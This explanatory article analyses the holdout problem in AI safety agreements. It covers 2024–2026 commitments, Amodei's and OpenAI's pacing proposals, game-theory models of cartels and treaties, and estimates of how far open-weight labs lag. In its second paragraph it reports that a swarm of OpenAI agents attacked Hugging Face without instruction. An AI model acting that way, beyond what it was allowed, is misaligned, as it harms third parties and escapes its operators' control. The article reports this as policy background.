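# AI safety agreements that some developers do not sign: the holdout problem

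## Who has agreed to what, and who stands outside

In an AI safety agreement, AI developers, or the governments that oversee them, promise one another to take certain precautions. Some precautions take little time, but others cause long delays. A company that postpones a release for three months, or stops a training run to repair its security, may lose customers to a rival that did neither. The holdout problem arises when some developers accept such delays and others don't. Those who stay out can sell what the others hold back, and fear of this may keep the rest from signing at all, even if they trust each other. Negotiators of fishing, climate and arms treaties have faced similar problems for decades.

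The question became practical for AI in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer without being told to.

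Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals publicly backed him within nine hours: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (until recently xAI) and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. As of early December, their public support is still most of the agreement that exists on the speed of development. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back some work on their own, but no group of labs has announced a binding commitment to slow down.

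### Members, outsiders, free riders and holdouts

Restraint means any agreed limit that slows a developer or reduces its sales, such as a delay in training or release, or a waiting period. A member is a developer or state that has joined the agreement. An outsider is one that has not joined, for whatever reason, including not having been invited. A free rider is an outsider that benefits from the safety that others' restraint provides. A holdout is an outsider that could join but stays out to gain from the members' restraint or to win better terms.

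Free riders and holdouts are easy to confuse. Suppose ten boats share a harbor and a shrinking stock of fish, and eight skippers agree to stay ashore in April, when the fish spawn. The ninth boat belongs to a pensioner who rows out to catch his dinner. Nobody invited him to the meeting, and by August he is catching more than he used to because the other eight stayed ashore. He is a free rider. The owner of the tenth boat, a trawler, came to the meeting and could afford a month ashore. He fishes through April because he has the grounds mostly to himself, and he has let the others know that he would stop if they paid him. He is a holdout, and also a free rider, since he too benefits from the larger stock in August.

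Members of an AI safety agreement can ignore a small developer that refuses to sign, but not a large one. Whether they should threaten the large developer or pay it to join depends on why it refuses, and it has a strong incentive to misreport its reasons. An outsider can also cause the accident that the members are trying to prevent, which would leave no shared safety for anyone to benefit from.

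A company can also be a member of one agreement and an outsider to another, and most of the large developers are.

### What developers have signed so far

The broadest agreement is also the oldest, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu AI. A few more joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several missed that date. The framework had to name thresholds beyond which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each signer also promised not to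 develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

The last promise is, on paper, the strongest kind of restraint, but each company sets its own thresholds, judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and faces no penalty for judging leniently. The document therefore required little of anyone in the short run, which probably helps explain why companies in California, Paris, Seoul, Abu Dhabi and Beijing all signed it.

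According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the large American developers agreed at a White House meeting in August 2026 to a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government a new model to review for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only through unnamed sources. By those accounts, it covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, and nobody has clearly defined either condition. It also seems to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify them. If so, as some competitors have noticed, the developers who release the least controllable models face no review.

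Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text runs to fewer than 400 words. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, and the signers agreed to four measures:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
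2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes what doesn't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single method of testing. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Musk, who signed it, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to an AFP report in The Standard. But Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that companies can't simply ignore such voluntary codes while calls for regulation grow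 louder. The signers wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's four steps into law.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft builds its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that both companies attended, and also reported a claim that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted the text. How much the missing signatures matter depends on what the signers gave up. The four measures require money and staff time, but they do not delay any training run or release. Microsoft is an outsider to the accord, but it would be a stretch to call it a holdout when the signers' restraint gives it so little to profit from.

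| Developer | Seoul Commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | signed | signed |
| Nvidia | joined later | signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | signed | attended, did not sign |
| Cohere, Mistral AI | signed | did not sign |
| Zhipu AI | signed | did not sign |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | did not sign | did not sign |

The United States, China, Britain and France all joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety of November 2023, but it is not binding. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. According to AFP, the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign. Nearly all the leading labs are in the United States and China.

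### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Amodei's September essay contains a plan in three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries settle on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
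3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately and unconditionally to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. A later agreement depends on this more than on anything else in the plan, since nobody will hold back for long on a rival's word alone. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the labs with letting evaluators in but says they get less access than employees because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

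In an essay summarized by the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei ranks four kinds of global coordination by how hard they would be to achieve. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to Cold War caps on missile numbers, would be harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest.

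Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as American companies' lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects that accept no limits would pull ahead. If the lead were eight months, for example, and outsiders kept their pace whatever the members of an agreement did, members could delay by eight months in total before losing their lead, and each waiting period would count toward that total.

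Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turns from what companies might promise to what Congress should require. Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) details Amodei's five principles, which would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks before general release, and also when they start to train a new frontier model or start to use one internally. They disclose serious incidents.
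2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or a third party that it authorizes, tests the models. The authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** This is the September step, now as a legal duty.
4. **A waiting period.** When a new model is a large advance, its developer waits roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
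5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period and the capability standards are real restraints, and they are the terms that would put a developer at a disadvantage if a competitor escaped them. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period on itself. Amodei's case for legislation is in effect an answer to the holdout problem. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A statute binds everyone it covers, willing or not, but only within one country, so a US law would bind a reluctant American startup but not a lab in Hangzhou.

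David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the many small firms that adapt models for their own business can't. That objection would be stronger if the principles applied to every model. Amodei aims them at the frontier and just below it, so the objection's force depends largely on where legislators would draw the line, and he has given no figure that would settle that. No bill is close to passage. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American legislation as largely stalled, with a possible opening in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

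OpenAI published its own statement on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose two principles. The first would limit how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, though the limits could change over time. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

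To locate the thresholds they would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and over a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ) )

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Two developers can compare their figures only if they score the same text, cut into tokens the same way, and if neither has trained on it. For an agreement with outsiders the measure has one attractive property. Anyone can compute the perplexity of an open-weight model without its developer's help, whereas for a closed model somebody needs access to the probabilities.

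OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's waiting period would expose members to competition from outsiders in different ways. The waiting period would delay members by 60 to 90 days per generation of models. OpenAI's capability threshold would hold members at one level until their safeguards pass, however long that takes, and an outsider who keeps going would eventually catch up. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that progress can continue without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage, and they complain of making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. But they don't put a number on any threshold or say what members should do about a developer that ignores it.

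### Nobody has signed a speed limit

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement, in an article reposted by Ya Libnan. No lab has announced an agreement with another lab to limit the speed of AI development. Labs could have a private understanding, but OpenAI's complaint that it can't tell what standards other labs follow suggests they don't. The closest thing to an agreement is the pair of matching pledges on embedded evaluators, which make a future limit easier to check but don't impose one.

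Antitrust law is a separate obstacle. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that paying subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the public endorsements of 12 September were an illegal deal to slow down. The case was still open in mid-November. *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (The Legal 500, 2026) collects the views of lawyers who consider joint safety testing lawful and a pact to slow down much riskier. Anyone drafting an agreement would therefore face this problem even if every outsider joined.

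### Three kinds of outsider

**Open-weight developers** publish the trained parameters of their models. Nolan names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as the ones whose releases repeatedly come close to the American frontier. This group poses a distinct problem for drafters because publication is irreversible. A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it after joining an agreement, but a company that has published its weights cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Even so, few people in the debate want to prohibit publishing weights. Anthropic, which might benefit commercially from restrictions on open-weight models, calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good and says it has never advocated a ban.

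Well-funded **new entrants** may not exist yet when the members sign. In August Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, left to found Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Nolan reports that the company wants AI to run cycles of scientific and engineering experiments, many at a time. There is no sign that Discovery Loop is building a model to rival Google's, but its founding shows how quickly people with the relevant knowledge can set up outside any agreement their old employer has signed. Alphabet, Google's parent, is among the investors and is supplying computing resources for at least the first year. A member that agreed to hold back its own research while funding a startup's would need monitoring, and a careful agreement would define "member" to include affiliates.

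**Chinese labs** are outsiders because no American statute binds them, and neither would a pact among companies in democratic countries. An Anthropic essay on AI leadership in 2028 describes them as far behind in computing power but "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. It is harder to say whether they are holdouts than most of the American debate assumes. A holdout has turned down an agreement it could have joined, and so far no one has asked DeepSeek or Alibaba to limit the pace of their AI development. Zhipu AI was invited to join a safety agreement in 2024 and signed it.

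The groups overlap heavily. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are both Chinese and open-weight, so adding "the open-weight threat" to "the Chinese threat" counts the same three companies twice. The overlap also determines which remedies can work. An American law could regulate an open-weight developer in Texas, but it would do little about weights that a Chinese lab has published, which a Texas firm can download.

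Microsoft is also an outsider, though it is neither new nor Chinese, and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of its AI division, says there is no way forward without regulation. Cohere, a Canadian lab that signed in Seoul, is another outsider and objects to who wrote the plan. According to the Associated Press, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote in response to Amodei's September essay that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting the limits. He may be bargaining for better terms, which would make Cohere a potential holdout, or he may be right about who would write the rules.

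### Google as the hard case

Google has signed the Seoul Commitments and the White House Accord, and Hassabis said on 12 September that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan site, Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. The count deserves some caution, but if it is roughly right, Google released about one major model every ten days in that period, after endorsing pacing in September.

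By the definitions above, Google is not a holdout, because there is no speed agreement for it to join, and it has broken no promise. The releases also do not prove that the endorsement was empty, since models that came out in October were in preparation well before September. Altman has described pacing as progress that stays rapid but is "slower than it otherwise could be", and outsiders cannot tell how fast Google would otherwise have gone. Hassabis, who made the endorsement, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, and the chair of a lab does not necessarily control its release calendar.

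A rival considering a six-week delay will look at what Google ships. A competitor that agrees in principle but releases on schedule has much the same effect on that rival as one that never agreed, and is harder to complain about. Drafters can help with this by asking each member to deposit its planned training and release dates with the embedded evaluators before any limit takes effect. Without that baseline, outsiders can't tell whether a member has slowed down.

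## Working out whether outsiders alone can stop an agreement

Members that deposit their release dates with embedded evaluators can check on one another, but companies that never signed have no such evaluators. A developer may therefore hesitate to join because it fears cheating, in which a fellow member signs and then trains a model in secret, or because it fears that outsiders, who have promised nothing, will openly race ahead. In the harbor example, the skippers who stay ashore in April could worry that one of the eight will slip out at night, or about the trawler, which everybody can see leaving.

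Better inspection eases the fear of cheating but not the fear of outsiders, since the trawler's owner isn't hiding anything. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, makes the same distinction for climate policy in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). He argues that any successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, must enforce participation as well as compliance.

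Writers on AI agreements have often started with the problem of cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the common criticism that states would gain too much by defecting from an AI agreement. It models a race between two major states or blocs and concludes that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a side's chance of winning. Both sides are parties to the agreement, so the model includes no outsiders.

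Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the pacing debate itself, again with two parties. Each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without a government or a contract, because each knows that speeding up would set off a race.

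Hidden progress makes this harder. If a firm can conceal its internal work for a lag of length L, a cheat builds a lasting lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half and progress stays hidden for six months, the cheat gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of risk, pacing fails once the lag exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator would help by shortening the lag.

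Even if the evaluators ensure that nobody cheats and everybody knows it, a developer may still have a good reason to refuse to sign.

### Ten developers who trust each other

Suppose ten equal developers can each race or hold back. A developer that holds back loses 3.5 in time and sales, but it also makes everyone a little safer, which is worth 1 to each developer, including those that race. If all ten race, each gets 0. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A developer that holds back alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so none will hold back alone.

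With k members, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k. Three members would each lose 0.5, but four would each gain 0.5, so an agreement needs only four developers who trust each other.

Outsiders in this version are free riders who do the members no harm. Now add the competitive loss, which is what a member loses to each outsider by holding back while the outsider does not. Customers who would have bought the member's delayed model buy the outsider's instead. Let each member lose 0.5 to each outsider, and let the outsider gain it:

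member's payoff = k − 3.5 − 0.5 × (10 − k)

outsider's payoff = k + 0.5 × k

Five members now get 5 − 3.5 − 2.5 = −1 each, so they refuse, even though each trusts the other four completely and all ten developers would be better off if everybody held back. Six members would get 6 − 3.5 − 2 = +0.5 each and agree. Outsiders alone can therefore stop an agreement, and whether they do depends on how many there are and how much each one takes from each member. If each outsider takes 0.25 from each member instead of 0.5, five members get 5 − 3.5 − 1.25 = +0.25 each and agree.

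If a signer loses c to each outsider, an agreement is worthwhile once the number of signers, k, reaches (3.5 + 10c) / (1 + c), rounded up to a whole number.

| Loss to each outsider | Fewest members for whom it pays | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.5 | (no outsiders) |

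An agreement among all ten developers is worthwhile however large the loss, because it leaves no outsiders to lose to. But a larger loss raises the number of developers who must sign. Suppose that three of the ten are Chinese labs that nobody has invited, which leaves seven. At a loss of 0.5, the agreement can survive one refusal among the seven, and at a loss of 1 it can't survive any. At a loss of 2 it is impossible, however much the seven trust each other.

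*To regulate or not* (2019) models a similar competitive loss in an AI race among any number of teams. In each round the teams divide a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed, and teams that skip safety precautions go faster. With ten teams, if the careless ones are twice as fast, a careful team's share of the market is 10 percent when everyone is careful, 9.1 percent when one team is careless and 6.7 percent when five are. The first careless team reduces each careful team's share by about 0.9 percentage points and the fifth by about 0.5. The constant loss in the ten-developer game is thus a simplification, and the first few outsiders may well do more damage than later ones. In the 2019 model, careless teams may also be found out, in which case customers stop using their products and the careful teams divide the whole market. If an agreement's members expect that to happen, the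 agreement can survive with more outsiders.

### Why six developers stay and a seventh leaves

An agreement can pay its members and still fall apart, if one of them would do even better outside. A self-enforcing agreement is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The test comes from research on price-fixing. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut output to raise the price, while the remaining firms sell as much as they like at that price. In their model the outsiders always earn more than the members. Write M(k) for a member's payoff and O(k) for an outsider's when there are k members. The cartel is stable if

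M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so that no member gains by leaving, and

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining.

In the example of ten developers with a competitive loss of 0.5, an outsider gets 9 when six have joined. If it joined too, it would be one of seven and get 2, so it stays out. Each of the six members gets 0.5. If one left, the remaining five would each get −1 by continuing to hold back, so they would race instead, which gives everyone 0. So the member stays. This assumes that the five stop holding back, either because holding back no longer benefits them or because the agreement has a minimum-participation clause, under which it binds no one until enough parties have joined.

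An agreement of seven, by contrast, will lose a member. Each member gets 2, but one that leaves gets 9, because the other six still come out ahead and keep holding back. Larger agreements lose members for the same reason. In an agreement of all ten developers, a member could raise its payoff from 6.5 to 13.5 by leaving. The ten would earn 65 in total if everyone held back, but the game settles at six members and a total of 39.

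With six signatories, each signatory gets 0.5 and each outsider gets 9, so every developer wants the agreement to exist and wants to be outside it. George Stigler described the same problem in 1950, in a passage that d'Aspremont and colleagues quote. He wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". The endorsements of Amodei's September essay may turn out to be encouragement without participation.

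The game doesn't determine which six developers join. It can also end with none joining, because the first few to sign gain nothing until a sixth does. For the same reason, each developer would prefer to be among the last asked.

A greater competitive loss makes the self-enforcing agreement larger. In every row of the table above, the only self-enforcing agreement is the smallest one that benefits its members, because it collapses if any member leaves. At a loss above 5.5, only an agreement of all ten developers benefits its members. Nobody can leave it without bringing back the race, but any one developer can also prevent it by refusing to sign. Fierce competition therefore makes an agreement much harder to start but holds it together once it exists. Whether "competition makes cooperation impossible" depends on how many of the competitors could be persuaded to sign.

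### Barrett's pessimism about treaties

Economists applied the cartel test to treaties because no court can compel a state to keep its word. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) separated two conditions. An agreement must be profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would with no agreement, and stable, meaning that nobody prefers to free-ride. In the ten-developer game, agreements of five are not profitable and agreements of seven are not stable. Carraro and Siniscalco found that, for pollution that crosses borders, some agreements meet both conditions, but they tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. They also found that members could pay others to join, but only if some countries could commit themselves. In a later review, *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997)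 likewise noted that an agreement can be profitable, and even the best outcome for everyone, without being self-enforcing.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was gloomier. He built two models, and in both of them treaties did little good when many countries shared the resource. A year later Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, worked through an example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's payoff is

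wQ − cq²/2

where Q is the total amount of pollution that all ten clean up, q is the country's own share of the work, and w and c set the size of the benefit and the cost. (This c has nothing to do with the competitive loss.) Every country benefits from the total, but each pays only for its own part, and the cost rises with the square of the effort.

In Barrett's example, each country gets 3,800 without a treaty. If three sign, each signer cleans up 120 units and each outsider cleans up 40. The FAO report puts the resulting payoffs at 4,600 for each member and 6,200 for each outsider. A fourth signer would get 5,600, less than the 6,200 it gets as an outsider, so the treaty stops at three. The treaty raises the total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would have raised it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

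This result follows from several assumptions. The countries are identical. Members set their cleanup jointly, so they do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. Outsiders take everyone else's choices as fixed. Nobody pays anyone to join, nobody restricts trade with outsiders, and a country that cleans up loses no business to one that doesn't. The most important assumption is that after a member leaves, the others reduce their cleanup only as far as is in their own interest. In a large treaty one departure changes very little, so the leaver saves a lot and is punished only mildly.

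Barrett also showed that the number depends heavily on the shape of the costs and benefits. With other formulas, the stable treaty included anywhere from no countries to all of them, but when many countries were involved, large treaties formed only where cooperation added little. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, reached a similar but more flexible conclusion, that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but three is too many for some problems, while 200 counts as small for others. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the "small stable coalitions" view of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco with a "grand stable coalition" view, which draws on a different branch of game theory and is much more optimistic about agreements that include everyone.

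The pessimism carries over to AI less than the figure of 12 percent might suggest. Barrett concluded that cooperation among only a few countries should bring substantial gains, though he did not think this was assured. His example of a success, the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, has four parties, and there are also few developers at the AI frontier. In the ten-developer game, the six members secure 39 of a possible 65, or 60 percent, largely because the competitive loss makes each of them afraid to bring the agreement down. Without that loss, only four would have joined, and they would have secured 26. The 12 and 60 percent figures come from toy models and should not be quoted in a negotiation. But outsiders, who make an agreement hard to sign, also give its members a reason to keep it afterwards, which Barrett's countries did not have.

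### Do outsiders or cheats break up cartels?

Price-fixing cartels are the closest thing to a test because they face both dangers. When members restrict output, the price rises for everyone in the industry, and outsiders sell as much as they can at the higher price. The higher price corresponds to safety in the game.

*What Determines Cartel Success* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews empirical studies of cartels and finds that the most common cause of collapse was entry by outsiders. In nineteen case studies, of industries ranging from bromine to tea, entry ended just over a third of the cartel episodes. Bargaining problems, such as quarrels over shares, ended about a quarter, the world wars 15 percent, and legal action a little over 10 percent. Cheating, which many economists had expected to be the main cause following a 1964 article by Stigler, ended three episodes, fewer than one in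 ten.

Levenstein and Suslow tabulate four larger samples, each with 23 to 71 cartel episodes. Cheating and disagreement ended 24 to 59 percent of the episodes, depending on the sample, while entry and competition from substitute products ended 16 to 41 percent. Cheating and disagreement were the more common cause in three samples, and the two causes tied in the fourth. The conflict with the case studies is smaller than it looks, because the larger samples put secret cheating and open quarrels in one category. In the case studies, those two combined also come to about a third, roughly level with entry.

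Cheating may be rare partly because cartels work so hard to prevent it. Successful cartels set up joint sales agencies or report their sales to each other or to a third party. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that cartels must invest so heavily in organization to succeed at all that cheating becomes a secondary issue. The low figure is therefore no reason to expect little cheating under an AI agreement without inspectors. If an agreement has inspectors, the figure suggests that cheating would be under control but outsiders would remain a problem.

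Entry also tends to become a bigger problem over time, because the longer a cartel keeps prices high, the more opportunity outsiders have to respond. Bargaining, by contrast, sometimes gets easier as members learn to deal with one another. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, using many legal and illegal methods, but each arrangement collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter too easily. Cartels in general last longer, about five years on average, though many collapse within one year and some survive for decades.

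These samples are not random, because economists know of many cartels only through prosecutions, and historians prefer to write about the ones that succeeded for a while. Also, a new saltworks could supply only so many customers, whereas a lab can offer its model to most of the world on the day of release. That would make outsiders a bigger threat to an AI agreement than to a cartel, except that a competitive model is surely much harder to build than a saltworks. Measurements are needed to show how much harder it is and how many months outsiders take to catch up.

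### Unequal developers, repeated play and a single reckless outsider

The ten developers in the game are identical, but real developers differ. Suppose the four outsiders still reduce each member's payoff by 2 in total, but one giant accounts for 1.7 of that and three startups for 0.1 each. Signing up all three startups would recover 0.3 for each member, while signing up the giant would recover 1.7, so the number of signatures would be a poor guide to whether the agreement can hold. Inequality can also help an agreement form. Barrett notes in the FAO report that when countries differ, some gain more than others from joining, which makes it easier to see who would go first. But inequality can make several agreements possible instead of one.

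The developers in the game also choose only once, whereas real ones release models every few months and can respond to each other's choices. Suppose all ten join and announce that if anyone leaves, everyone will race from then on. A developer that leaves gets 13.5 in the first round and 0 in every later round, while each member gets 6.5 in every round if all ten stay. Over three rounds, staying yields 19.5, so any developer that cares enough about the third round will stay. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for their two firms. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing if and only if each firm does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

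With ten developers, the threat is harder to believe. After one leaves, the other nine get 5 each if they keep holding back and 0 if they carry out the threat, so they would be strongly tempted to forgive. With two firms, the threat is more credible because a departure leaves no agreement to preserve. Barrett allowed for the temptation to forgive in the second of his 1994 models, in which countries meet repeatedly but never make a threat that they would later prefer to drop, and he still found that treaties with many parties do little. Another part of the FAO report concludes from a repeated game that when the gains from cooperation are large, only a small number of countries can sustain an agreement, if any can.

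Evidence from cartels also counts against relying on retaliation. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to end for reasons other than prosecution. Drafters should probably hesitate to rely on a threat to abandon the agreement.

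The game's hardest assumption to defend is that each member adds one unit of safety whatever the others do. That may be roughly right for the risk that someone steals or misuses a model, since fewer careless developers mean fewer chances for either. It is wrong for a catastrophe that a single developer can cause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable of the two firms, so if one races, the other's restraint cannot keep the danger low for long.

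In the extreme case, restraint produces no safety at all unless all ten developers hold back. If only nine joined, they would lose 3.5 each by holding back and another 0.5 each to the outsider, which leaves them at −4. If all ten joined, each would still get 6.5. The outsider would therefore do better by joining, because even if the other nine carried on without it, it would get only the 4.5 it took from them and no benefit from safety. A developer that understands the danger then has a strong reason to sign, and the one that ruins the agreement is likely to be one that doesn't believe in the danger or that the others have no way to reach.

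Most real cases probably fall between the two versions of the game. An outsider well behind the frontier can't yet cause the catastrophe that members are holding back to avoid, so the members' restraint does reduce the risk, but only until the outsider catches up.

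## Estimating how fast outsiders would catch up

Whether and when outsiders would overtake an agreement's members depends on how many months behind the outsiders are, how much the members would slow down, and how fast the outsiders would progress in the meantime. Members choose their own slowdown, and several groups have measured the outsiders' lag. The outsiders' speed is the hardest of the three to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

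The lead is the number of months outsiders need to match what members can do today. Nobody can measure this directly because it is a forecast, so researchers measure how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the outsiders' best one now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. If an outsider releases a model in June that matches one a member released in February, the backward-looking gap is four months. But the outsider will match the member's June model by October only if it progresses as fast from June to October as the member did from February to June. That may be a fair assumption in an ordinary year, but an agreement to slow down could change how fast both members and outsiders progress.

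### How far behind the outsiders are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

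That rule is generous to the open models. If an open model's own score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows from four months to six. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 and came out the previous November. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

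Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At that pace, an open-weight developer would need about eight months to reach the current frontier, twice the headline figure.

Epoch gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that part of the difference may come from outside companies that host open models badly.

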